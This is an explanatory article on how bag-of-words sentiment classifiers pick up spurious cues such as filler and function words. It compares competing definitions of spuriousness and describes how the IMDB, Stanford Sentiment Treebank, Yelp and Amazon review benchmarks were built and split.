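# Spurious word cues in sentiment classifiers: injected filler words, review benchmarks and accuracy under shift

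## How a bag-of-words sentiment classifier works and how it is tested

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion of something, usually a film, a book or a product. Companies use it to track what customers write about them, and researchers use it to test text-processing methods, partly because many reviews carry a star rating that can serve as the correct answer. Most systems learn from reviews already marked positive or negative by computing which features of the texts go with which label.

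That procedure does not restrict the program to words that express an opinion. If people who liked a film write "honestly" more often than people who disliked it, the program treats "honestly" as evidence for a positive label, just as it does "wonderful". This effect is easiest to study in the simplest classifiers, where each word's contribution is a single number that can be inspected directly.

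Sentiment classifiers work badly when people choose the opinion words by intuition instead of learning them from data. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science graduate students to list words that mark positive and negative film reviews, then counted those words to classify 1,400 reviews, half positive and half negative. The lists contained sensible words such as "dazzling", "gripping", "awful" and "boring", but they gave the right label for only 58% and 64% of the reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. The first student's list produced ties for 75% of the reviews, mostly because none of its ten words occurred. After a quick look at word frequencies in the data, including the test reviews, the researchers made a third list of fourteen items that reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark. Pang and colleagues doubted that anyone would have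 proposed either by introspection, though both made sense to them afterwards ("still" appears in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing"). This early result supported learning cues from data, including cues that people would be unlikely to choose themselves.

### Reviews as word counts

A learned classifier needs its texts as numbers. The simplest conversion is the bag of words: list every word in the training reviews, then represent each review by how often it contains each of them, ignoring their order. Two invented reviews come out like this:

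| | a | dull | film | fun | honestly | one | scene | songs | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly dull, with one fun scene" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A fun film with fun songs" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is the vector of one review. Real vectors have thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero.

The first row also shows that the conversion discards word order. "Fun, with one honestly dull scene" expresses roughly the opposite opinion but yields the same nine numbers, so any classifier that uses only these counts must give both reviews the same label. Pang and colleagues found a longer version of this problem in real reviews, where a writer lists everything that should have made the film brilliant and then says it fails.

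Some classifiers record only whether a word occurs, as 1 or 0. Others use TF-IDF weighting, which multiplies a word's share of the text by the logarithm of the ratio of all texts to texts containing the word, so words found in nearly every text get weights close to zero. The course slides *Text Classification* (2026) give a worked example with three tiny documents.

### From counts to a label

Logistic regression is a standard classifier for such vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a draft chapter of their textbook, give its score as a constant plus a weighted sum:

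score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the count of one word, each w is that word's weight, and b is the constant. A second formula turns the score into the probability that the review is positive:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The classifier outputs "positive" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the score is above zero.

Suppose training gives "dull" a weight of −1.6, "fun" +1.1, "honestly" +0.7, and every other word and the constant zero. "Honestly dull, with one fun scene" then scores +0.7 − 1.6 + 1.1 = +0.2, which converts to a probability of 0.55 and a positive label. Deleting "honestly" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but it lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the label becomes negative.

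One "honestly" adds 0.7 to the score regardless of the surrounding words, which roughly doubles the odds of a positive label (e^0.7 is about 2.0). But it changes the label only when the rest of the review scores between −0.7 and 0. A review that scores −3 without the word scores −2.3 with it and stays negative. The number of predictions a filler word can flip depends on both its weight and how many reviews score close to the boundary.

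An example in the textbook has the same property, apparently by accident. Jurafsky and Martin score a mixed but favourable film review on six hand-made features, including the numbers of positive words, negative words, and first- and second-person pronouns, using weights they assume. The review scores 0.83 and is classified as positive, with probability 0.70. Its three pronouns add 1.5 to that score. If the pronoun count were zero and nothing else changed, the review would score −0.67 and be classified as negative.

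### Where the weights come from

Training a logistic regression means searching for the weights and constant that minimise the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the training reviews. A positive review with a predicted probability of 0.70 costs 0.36. If the correct label were negative, the same prediction would cost 1.2. For a single review, the slope of the loss with respect to one word's weight is

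(predicted probability − correct label) × count of the word

where the correct label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope.

That formula does not use the word's meaning. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step on a positive review that contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative words. Each list has one weight, and all weights start at zero. The step raises the weight for positive words to 0.15 and the weight for negative words to 0.10. The second weight rises because the negative words appeared in a positive review, and only further reviews can lower it. Further reviews will not remove the positive weight of "honestly" if the word keeps appearing more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

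How much weight it ends up with depends on the other words. At the minimum of the loss the slopes are zero, so the errors on reviews containing a given word cancel out. Say that 100 training reviews contain "honestly" once each and 60 of them are positive. The predicted probabilities for those 100 reviews must then add up to 60. If the other words already bring the total to 60, "honestly" needs no weight at all; if they bring it only to 55, "honestly" gets a positive weight and makes up the difference. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, puts this as an advantage of the method: it learns all the weights jointly, so correlated features do not count double. (In practice training usually adds regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a word which by luck occurs in only one class from getting an extreme value, and which pulls on "honestly" and "wonderful" alike.)

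Naive Bayes arrives at a linear score with no search, just by counting. For two classes, the formulas that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give come down to this weight:

weight = ln (frequency of the word in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews)

A word's frequency in a class is its share of all the words in that class's reviews, and the constant is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative reviews. If "honestly" makes up 2 of every 10,000 words in positive reviews and 1 of every 10,000 in negative ones, its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. Most implementations first add one to every count so that a word missing from one class does not have a frequency of zero. Each word's weight is calculated separately, so two words that always occur together both count in full.

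The textbook's practice data consist of three negative miniature reviews ("just plain boring" is one) and two positive ones, "very powerful" and "the most fun film of the summer". Jurafsky and Martin compute the frequencies of three words and leave the rest to the reader. The formula, with one added to every count, gives these weights for four of the words:

| Word | Occurrences in negative reviews | Occurrences in positive reviews | Weight |
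|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 2 | +1.26 |
| fun | 0 | 1 | +0.85 |
| boring | 1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| and | 2 | 0 | −0.94 |

"The" counts for more than "fun" because one positive reviewer used "the" twice, and "and" counts for more than "boring" because two negative reviewers used "and". With only five reviews, these differences are accidental. More data would remove them, but not real differences in how people write positive and negative reviews.

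Wang and Manning (2012) combined the two approaches in *Baselines and Bigrams*. They used naive Bayes log ratios as the input values of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training texts. This hybrid performed well on both sentiment and topic tasks.

### Function words, stop words and filler words

"The" and "honestly" are both poor evidence of an opinion, but the usual remedy, removing stop words, discards only "the". Stop words are very common words on a fixed list that software discards before training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two ways to get such a list, taking the 10 to 100 most frequent words in the training data or downloading a ready-made one. Most stop words are function words, which have a mainly grammatical role, such as "the", "of" and "it", but the person compiling the list chooses which words to include.

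A filler word is one that a writer could add to a review without changing the opinion. Whether a word is filler depends on the sentence. "Honestly" is filler in "honestly, a dull film" but not in "the film deals honestly with grief". Removing stop words would normally leave "honestly" in place, because it is not among the 100 most common words. It can also delete "not", a very common function word that isn't filler.

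According to Jurafsky and Martin, removing stop words does not improve performance in most text classification, and it is more common to keep the entire vocabulary. Pang and colleagues also used no stop list. To handle negation, they tagged every word between "not" or a similar word and the next punctuation mark, but this made hardly any difference to accuracy. An ordinary bag-of-words classifier therefore has weights for "the" and "of", and both affect the score of nearly every review.

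### What a random split can detect

Researchers measure accuracy by splitting the labelled reviews at random, training the classifier on one part and finding the share of the other part that it labels correctly. The held-out part is called an in-distribution test set because its reviews come from the same source as the training reviews and were collected in the same way. In cross-validation, researchers split the reviews into several parts, called folds, test on each fold once after training on the others, and average the results.

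Pang and colleagues used three folds. They had collected 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews from an Internet newsgroup, stripped out the ratings that supplied the labels, and drawn 700 of each kind at random. Their vocabulary was the 16,165 words (punctuation marks included) that occurred at least four times. They trained naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a maximum entropy classifier, which is an older name for logistic regression. Accuracies are in percent:

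| Features | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words, counted | 78.7 | not run | 72.8 |
| All words, present or absent | 81.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| 2,633 adjectives only | 77.0 | 77.7 | 75.1 |
| 2,633 most frequent words | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

All of these beat the hand-written lists. The figures in *Thumbs up?* are broadly in line with later ones. For example, *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) reports 79.59% for naive Bayes and 85.03% for a support vector machine on single words.

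In the last two rows, words chosen only for their frequency did better than an equal number of adjectives by 3 to 6 points, even though adjectives are where one would look for opinions and made up almost all of the students' lists. Because no stop list was used, the frequent words include function words as well as common adjectives and verbs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the function words contributed.

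Accuracy figures can't reliably show whether a classifier relies on spurious cues. If "the" leans positive by chance in the training half of a random split, it probably won't lean the same way in the test half, and the misplaced weight will lower accuracy. But a correlation that comes from the source of the reviews is in both halves. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which goes with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films are well liked. Wang and Culotta's bag-of-words logistic regression gave such names large weights, and "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, had a larger negative weight than "failure". They point out that these cues often don't lower test accuracy, because the test reviews contain the same correlations.

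Spurious cues can even raise test accuracy. In an invented test set of 1,000 reviews, 90 contain "honestly" and score between −0.7 and 0 on their other words. Of these 90, 54 are positive. "Honestly" has a weight of +0.7, which moves all 90 over the boundary, so the classifier labels them positive and is right on 54. Without the word, it labels all 90 negative and is right on 36. Removing "honestly" would therefore lower accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In a test set of the same size from another website, where only 36 of 90 such reviews are positive, removing it would raise accuracy by 1.8 points.

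Cues of this kind could have affected the 2002 results. Pang and colleagues kept fewer than 20 reviews per author for each label so that a few prolific writers would not dominate, but their 2,053 reviews still came from only 144 people, and one film could have as many as 27 reviews. They balanced the folds by label but do not describe trying to keep each writer's or film's reviews within a single fold. A reviewer's pet phrase or an actor's name could therefore have helped the classifier as much on the test reviews as in training, though the 82.9% accuracy is not enough to determine whether it did.

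Newer classifiers don't use word counts, but researchers commonly test them on the same kind of split. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a neural network trained to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning trains it further on labelled reviews to classify sentiment. Large language models are much bigger networks trained to predict the next word. Stanford's lecture slides *Text Classification and Naive Bayes* list two ways to use them for this task: fine-tuning them as classifiers or prompting them for a label. None of these networks has a single weight that records what "honestly" contributes, so to find out, a researcher has to change the text and see whether the label changes.

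## When a word's link to the label counts as spurious

A classifier makes a mistake if adding "honestly" to a review changes its answer from negative to positive, but it may well be right to change from positive to negative when "not" is added. Neither word names an opinion, so distinguishing the two cases requires a definition of "spurious", and researchers use several conflicting definitions.

In statistics a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from something else that influences both. Few machine-learning researchers use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12 of them. In 126 papers the complaint was that a correlation fails to carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant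 to the task, in 80 that it could do harm, and in 53 that a person would not use it. (Some papers made more than one of these complaints.)

### Changing the word and keeping the opinion

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, use "spurious" in close to its statistical sense. They call the correlation between a feature and a label spurious if intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies, or vice versa. The two are correlated because they share a cause, which is known as confounding.

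"Spielberg" is spurious because a favourable review stays favourable when another director's name replaces it. "Amazing" is genuine, since replacing it with "dreadful" would usually reverse the review's opinion. "The" counts as spurious because removing it almost never changes an opinion. Wang and Culotta used a similar rule, calling a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in labelling the sentence. Their two annotators applied the rule to words with large weights and agreed 96% of the time, so the judgement is easy for many of the words a classifier relies on most. The annotators differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

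"Not" is harder. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, handle it by splitting the causal definition into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity covers texts that contain the word and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if some other fitting word stood there.
- The probability of sufficiency covers texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

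"Spielberg" is low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is high on necessity because removing it from "not worth seeing" leaves a recommendation. It is low on sufficiency because plenty of favourable reviews also contain it. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which makes "not" spurious, but they argue that a good model must depend on it. It would be a mistake for the model to label every review containing "not" as negative.

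The distinction also affects testing. To check for reliance on "Spielberg", a researcher can swap the name and see whether the prediction changes. Swapping "not" should change the prediction, so the researcher has to keep it and change the words around it, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem with another cue that is necessary but not sufficient, the overlap in wording between two sentences when the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow, RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT, was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another.

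Both probabilities are averages over contexts. "Titanic" normally has no effect on a review's sentiment, but if a reviewer says a film is on the same level as *Titanic*, the title conveys the whole opinion. Joshi and colleagues concede that, on a strict reading, every word is arguably spurious, because context can always change a word's contribution.

### Requiring every word to be uninformative

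Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) build on that conclusion in *Competency Problems*, arguing that all correlations between a simple feature and a label are spurious in any task that requires understanding language. With two labels, a dataset has no spurious correlations between single words and labels when exactly half of the texts containing any given word are positive. Their example is "amazing", which goes with praise in real film reviews but also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a competent reader would not decide by it alone. They grant that the correlation is useful to anyone who only wants accurate labels, but they object to treating that accuracy as evidence of understanding.

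A bag-of-words classifier can learn nothing from data that satisfy this condition. A logistic regression that starts with every weight at zero gives every review a probability of 0.5. If a word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and its weight stays at zero. If that holds for every word, and the two labels are equally common, training doesn't change the model. By this standard, everything a bag-of-words classifier normally learns is spurious, including the link between "wonderful" and a positive label.

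*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label. A person can easily classify these reviews, but a model that scores a review by adding its word weights to a constant cannot get all four right. The two positive reviews together contain the same four words as the two negative reviews, so each pair's scores add up to the four word weights plus twice the constant. To classify every review correctly, that sum would have to be both above and below zero, which is impossible.

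A model that uses word pairs can fit all four, either by learning what "not" does or by memorising the pairs. If it has memorised "very good" as positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Pairs would therefore need balancing too, and then longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. They also doubt that balancing is the right aim, because they think language systems, like readers, should be able to fall back on an expression's usual meaning when the context doesn't settle it. On that view, a classifier is right to count "amazing" as praise unless something else in the review contradicts it.

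### Links that hold in other data

In Bell and Wang's sample, the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails on new data. "Spielberg" stops predicting a positive review when he makes a bad film. "Amazing" should work in reviews of films, hotels and kettles. Researchers can't tell in advance whether "the" will hold up, so they have to measure it in both the original and the new reviews. The weakness of this definition is that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, as Bell and Wang observe, and no correlation survives every possible change. For example, a cue can be sound for next year's film reviews but spurious for restaurant reviews.

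Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, connect changes of domain with changes of wording. They start from some aspect Z of a text that ought not to matter, such as a film's genre. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives the same output for a text X whatever value Z had taken:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

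A classifier whose predicted rating changes when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler" fails this condition. Suppose that reviewers' opinions cause what they write, and that two domains share this causal process and the same proportion of each rating, differing only in the non-causal association between genre and rating. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in the first domain also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant classifiers in the second. The result compares only invariant classifiers, so a classifier that uses genre may still do better where the old correlation persists.

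The theorem takes Z as given, and Veitch and colleagues say the analyst has to judge which dependencies are spurious for each use. In one of their examples, a program predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change that prediction, so "great" is a spurious cue in this case.

Under Gardner and colleagues' condition, each of the four words is spurious unless half of the reviews containing it are positive, but the causal and domain definitions distinguish among them.

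| Word | Does changing it change the opinion? | Does its link to the label hold in other reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | Hardly ever: spurious | Not reliably: spurious |
| the | Hardly ever: spurious | Unknown until someone measures it |
| not | Often: genuine, but not enough alone | Depends on how often people write "not bad" |
| amazing | Usually: genuine | Usually: genuine |

### Eisenstein's pizza reviews

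In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used invented restaurant sentences to show why these definitions cannot be merged. Each sentence combines a food ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("was" or "was not") and a description ("delicious", "disappointing"). Only the linking phrase and the description determine the sentiment.

Suppose reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. Eisenstein gives favourable pizza sentences and unfavourable sushi sentences a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the opposite combinations (1 − α)/4 each. A pizza sentence is then favourable with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 57.5% when α is 0.15. "Pizza" therefore predicts the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α is negative and "pizza" predicts an unfavourable label instead.

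The reverse can happen as well. Let half of the favourable sentences be like "was delicious" and half like "was not disappointing", and let the unfavourable ones divide in the same way between "was disappointing" and "was not delicious". Now neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts anything, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. (Schwartz and Stanovsky's four reviews have the same structure.)

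Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable sentences, and "not" appears in 10% of the favourable ones and 30% of the unfavourable ones. Only a quarter of the sentences with "not" are then favourable, and naive Bayes gives the word a weight of about ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.1. This weight reflects how much more often reviewers use "not" when they are displeased, rather than how "not" changes the meaning of the word after it. It therefore lowers the score of "not bad", even though the phrase is favourable. A bag-of-words classifier can thus rely on a word for the wrong reason even when the word does affect sentiment.

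Eisenstein concludes that an uneven split between the labels is necessary but not sufficient for a word's correlation with the label to be spurious in the causal sense. He would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them would leave it the same. He argues that such words tend to fail on new data because the frequency of an expression varies across domains, while its meaning mostly stays the same. This is the most workable definition for sentiment classifiers because it counts "Spielberg" as spurious but not "amazing". Applying it requires knowing enough about reviews to say which changes should leave the label the same.

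### Telling a real lean from luck

Whether a word predicts the label at all is something one can compute. Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic, which measures how far the share of positive texts among those containing the word, p̂, lies from the share p₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of texts containing the word. If a word appears in 400 reviews, 230 of them positive, its positive share is 0.575. When half of all reviews are positive, the difference from the overall share is 0.075, the denominator is 0.025, and z is 3.0. If the word had the same share but appeared in only 40 reviews, the denominator would be 0.079 and z would be 0.95.

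| Reviews with the word | Positive | z | Chance of so large a positive lean by luck | Naive Bayes weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 | 0.95 | 17% | 0.30 |
| 400 | 230 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 2,300 | 9.5 | practically zero | 0.30 |

Assuming that the positive and negative reviews contain equally many words, the weight here is ln(230/170) in every row. The word's z measures how confident one can be that the lean will show up again in more reviews from the same source. It does not measure how much a classifier will use the word, since the weight is the same in every row.

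Because z grows with the square root of n, more words become significant in a larger collection even if people's writing habits stay the same. In Gardner and colleagues' model, whoever assembles the data discards a fraction r of the negative texts containing a word. The word's expected positive share is then 1/(2 − r), so an r of 0.26 is enough to produce 57.5%. Collecting more texts in the same way reduces the random scatter around that share but does not move it towards one half. When they checked a dataset, a random 24% of it had far fewer significant words than the whole.

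Large vocabularies need a stricter threshold, because about 38 of 28,000 harmless words would exceed z = 3 by chance. Gardner and colleagues, whose vocabulary was that size, divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which puts the threshold close to z = 5. At that threshold, a word that appears in 400 reviews is significant if at least about 62% of them are positive, while for a word in 10,000 reviews about 52.5% is enough.

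That favours function words. The dataset was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The two words with the highest z for "neither" were "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues also count every occurrence of a word separately. This hardly matters in short sentences, but a long review may contain "the" sixteen times, all under one label. Counting those as sixteen independent observations would multiply z by four without adding any evidence.

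### How weak cues add up, and why training keeps them

A weight of 0.30 raises the odds of a positive label only from even to 1.35 to 1, but a review contains many words. If ten words each have that weight and are independent given the label, they add 3.0 to the score and raise the odds to about 20 to 1. That is enough to bring a review that scored −3 on its opinion words up to the boundary. Usually some of the ten would have a weight of −0.30 instead. With seven positive and three negative words, the odds are about 3.3 to 1, which is still higher than most people would think justified by ten words that express no opinion.

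Training gives these words weight because doing so lowers the loss, even if only slightly. If nothing else in the 400 reviews helps predict the label, a classifier with a weight of zero assigns each review a probability of 0.5, and the average cross-entropy loss is 0.693. A weight of 0.30 raises the probability to 0.575 and lowers the average loss to 0.682.

Accuracy has the same defect. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, note that a model trained to maximise accuracy on the texts containing a word is justified in favouring the word's usual label. They therefore compare accuracy on texts where the word has its usual label (the 230) with accuracy on texts where it has an unusual one (the 170). A model that ignores the word should make errors at the same rate in both. They pooled the 50 words most strongly linked to each label and tested fine-tuned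 copies of RoBERTa-large. On SNLI and a duplicate-question dataset, the models did better on the usual labels by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁶ trials. On a further dataset with weaker correlations, the evidence ranged from fairly strong to borderline. They left out stop words, whose frequency alone gives them high z-scores. They also avoided sentiment and chose tasks where few people would dispute that a single word should be uninformative. The results show that networks with access to word order still pick up single-word cues, but not how strongly they do so in reviews.

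Regularisation is of limited help because it mainly shrinks weights that rest on few reviews. Suppose a penalty of five times the squared weight is added to the loss summed over all reviews. The word that leans 23 to 17 in 40 reviews then has its weight reduced from 0.30 to 0.15, but the word that leans 230 to 170 in 400 reviews only drops from 0.30 to 0.27. Common function words also have small leans attested in many reviews, so they keep most of their weight.

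Correlated words complicate this in two ways. First, if "honestly" and "wonderful" always occurred together and needed a combined weight of 1.0, the squared penalty would be 5 with all the weight on "wonderful" and 2.5 with half on each. The classifier would therefore give "honestly" a weight of 0.5, which would still count when the word appeared in a review of a dull film. Second, if the ten weak words always appeared together, perhaps because one group of writers habitually used them, they would contain no more information than one word, and the true odds would be 1.35 to 1. Naive Bayes would still calculate odds of 20 to 1. Regularised logistic regression would spread the weight of 0.30 over all ten, so adding one of them to a review would move the score by only 0.03, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores such words.

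### Function words that carry opinion

Function words can express opinions, which is the strongest objection to treating all of them as spurious. "Not" is the clearest example. "Moving but flawed" and "flawed but moving" contain the same three words, but readers give more weight to the adjective that follows "but". Even "the" can affect sentiment, since "a film of the year 1994" gives a date and "the film of the year" is high praise.

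It can be hard to judge which words are irrelevant to sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues list heavily weighted words that they call seemingly irrelevant, including "it", "its", "my", "has" and "both" on the positive side and "cannot", "even", "instead" and "your" on the negative side. Most readers would agree about "has", but deleting "cannot" from "I cannot recommend this" reverses the opinion. Kaushik and colleagues say that people revising a review to reverse its sentiment never change these words, yet their table of edits lists "even" among the words that people both removed and inserted when they turned negative reviews positive.

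Whether a pronoun counts as spurious can depend on which direction of cause one considers. *Narrative framing of consumer sentiment in online restaurant reviews* (2014), an analysis of 900,000 reviews, found that negative ones, especially of expensive restaurants, were more likely to have features of stories about trauma. A passage from the research, quoted in the blog post *Narrative framing in restaurant reviews*, describes one-star reviewers as portraying themselves as victims and using "we" to find solace in company. Replacing "we waited an hour" with "I waited an hour" doesn't make the review any kinder, so "we" looks spurious. But the bad evening led the diner to write "we", and a good one might have led to different pronouns. Kaushik and colleagues' "or vice versa" allows for this direction of cause, and on that reading "we" is not spurious. Eisenstein calls the choice of direction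 somewhat vexed, since one can treat the text as an effect of the writer's opinion, or the label as an effect of the text that an annotator reads. Star ratings fit the first description better, because the diner who writes the review also picks the stars.

Whether a word's link to the label is spurious therefore depends on how the word is used. Joshi and colleagues suggest estimating this by having a language model replace the word in many texts and asking people to label the results. They add that knowledge of the task is often enough without such an experiment. This is true of "Spielberg" but much less clear for "even", "but" and "we".

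## How review benchmarks are made and what their labels measure

Researchers mostly use the same few collections of reviews to study whether words like "the" or "honestly" lean positive. The people who built these collections chose which reviews to keep, how to turn star ratings into labels and which reviews to hold out for testing. Those choices affect which cues a classifier can learn and whether a test will expose them.

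Reviews became the usual material because many come with ratings that can serve as labels. Pang and colleagues chose film reviews in 2002 because large collections were already online and reviewers often summed up their verdict in a rating that a program could extract, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Turney had already found film reviews the hardest of several kinds to classify, with 65.83% accuracy on a set of 120, so they weren't chosen for being easy. The Amazon set has four million reviews labelled without any human annotation, whereas the hand-labelled Stanford Sentiment Treebank took about 645,000 human judgements for fewer than 12,000 sentences.

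### IMDB

The IMDB set was made in response to a flaw in an older collection. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) identified the film discussed in each of 2,000 reviews that Pang and Lee had released in 2004. For 1,299 of them, the collection included another review of the same film. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had only positive or only negative reviews, whereas at most 203 would be expected if each label were an independent coin toss. In the standard folds, about half the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label, so a classifier could use characters' names as cues.

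The new set from Maas and colleagues has 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, with at most 30 for any film. Half are for training and half for testing, and no film appears in both halves. Users of the site rate films from 1 to 10. A rating of 4 or less makes a review negative, a rating of 7 or more makes it positive, and the set excludes reviews in between. The two labels are equally common.

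Using different films in the training and test halves keeps a classifier from doing better on the test reviews by learning cues specific to one film, such as its title, characters and plot. Words that many films share can still help. Spielberg's name can appear in both halves because his films can, and if horror films get worse reviews than dramas, "zombie" will be a negative cue in both. The limit of 30 reviews applies to each film, not each writer, so a prolific reviewer's habits could also help on the test reviews.

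A bag-of-words support vector machine scored 87.80% on the new set and 85.45% on the old one. The new training set was also nearly fourteen times as large, so the higher score doesn't mean the film-specific words had been useless. For their own model, Maas and colleagues dropped the 50 most frequent words but kept the other stop words, reasoning that some, such as negations, indicate sentiment.

### Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

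Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, needed a way to find the positive sentences in long reviews without labelling any by hand. They downloaded 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews and marks each "fresh" or "rotten". A snippet is a striking extract, usually a single sentence, and took the label of the review it came from. Half the snippets are positive.

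A sentence can express a different opinion from the review it appears in. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues give an example in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. A critic wrote that a film "feels empty and unsatisfying", but the snippet counts as positive because the full review awarded three stars out of five.

Socher and colleagues therefore replaced the labels. They removed leftover HTML code from the snippets and discarded 57 that were in foreign languages. A parser then divided the rest into 11,855 sentences and broke each sentence into smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words, which gave 215,154 different phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random batches of ten, so they usually rated a phrase without seeing the rest of its sentence.

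The labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank record what readers understood rather than the rating the writer gave. Raters also labelled function words, and found "the", "and" and "but" neutral. Training on the phrase labels gives a classifier direct evidence that "the" expresses no opinion on its own, which star ratings can't provide. Three neural networks that combine words according to a sentence's grammar gained between 2.9 and 5.6 percentage points in accuracy when trained on phrase labels as well as sentence labels. Socher and colleagues attributed the gain to the networks learning how the parts of a sentence interact, but didn't test whether the networks also came to rely less on function words.

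The two-class version of this set, SST-2, leaves out the neutral sentences.

### Yelp and Amazon

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) needed far more text because they wanted to train networks that read letters instead of words. They took 299,000 negative and 299,000 positive reviews from the 1,569,264 that the business-review site Yelp had released.

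It is unclear how the researchers treated Yelp's middling reviews. They write that one and two stars count as negative and "3 and 4" as positive, but don't mention five stars. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) interprets this as dropping the five-star reviews. In that case, lukewarm reviews count as positive and the most enthusiastic ones are missing. The wording could also be a mistake, since the same researchers handled Amazon's three-star reviews differently.

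The Amazon reviews span 18 years and come from 6.6 million users. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the paper, describes how the researchers selected them. They kept reviews of 100 to 1,014 characters, because 1,014 was the most their network could take in. They also removed many duplicates and excluded three-star reviews, because some are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

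| Stars | Reviews in the source | Share of the source | Reviews in the two-class set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,746,559 | 7.9% | 1,275,000 negative |
| 2 | 1,791,219 | 5.2% | 725,000 negative |
| 3 | 2,892,566 | 8.3% | none |
| 4 | 6,551,166 | 18.9% | 725,000 positive |
| 5 | 20,705,260 | 59.7% | 1,275,000 positive |

After three-star reviews are removed, the source has six positive reviews for every negative one. Balancing the labels prevents a classifier from reaching 86% accuracy by calling everything positive, but it also moves the decision boundary. Assuming that balancing changes only the proportions of the labels, someone who trains on the balanced set and then classifies Amazon's ordinary reviews should add ln 6, or about 1.8, to every score. A weight of +0.7 for "honestly" would then flip reviews that scored between −2.5 and −1.8 before this adjustment, instead of those between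 −0.7 and 0. These ranges probably contain different numbers of reviews, so a filler word may change a different share of predictions in use than on a balanced benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues drew the training and test reviews at random and don't describe keeping all reviews of a product, or all reviews by a writer, in the same set. Brand names can therefore serve as cues in both sets. Removing duplicates at least kept exact copies of training reviews out of the test set.

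### Which cues the sets contain

Some of the cues that could get into these sets are well documented, while others are only plausible.

| Cue | What lets it in or keeps it out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings written in the text | Some builders removed them, but IMDB reviews still contain some | Documented in the data and in trained classifiers |
| Characters, titles and plots | Random splits let them in; IMDB's split by film blocks them | Overlap of films documented; its effect on accuracy plausible |
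| Actors and directors | Splitting by film doesn't block them | Documented as large weights |
| Genre | Splitting by film doesn't block it | Plausible |
| A reviewer's style | Builders limited it only where they capped reviews per writer | Plausible |
| Length | Amazon's limits narrow the range | Plausible |
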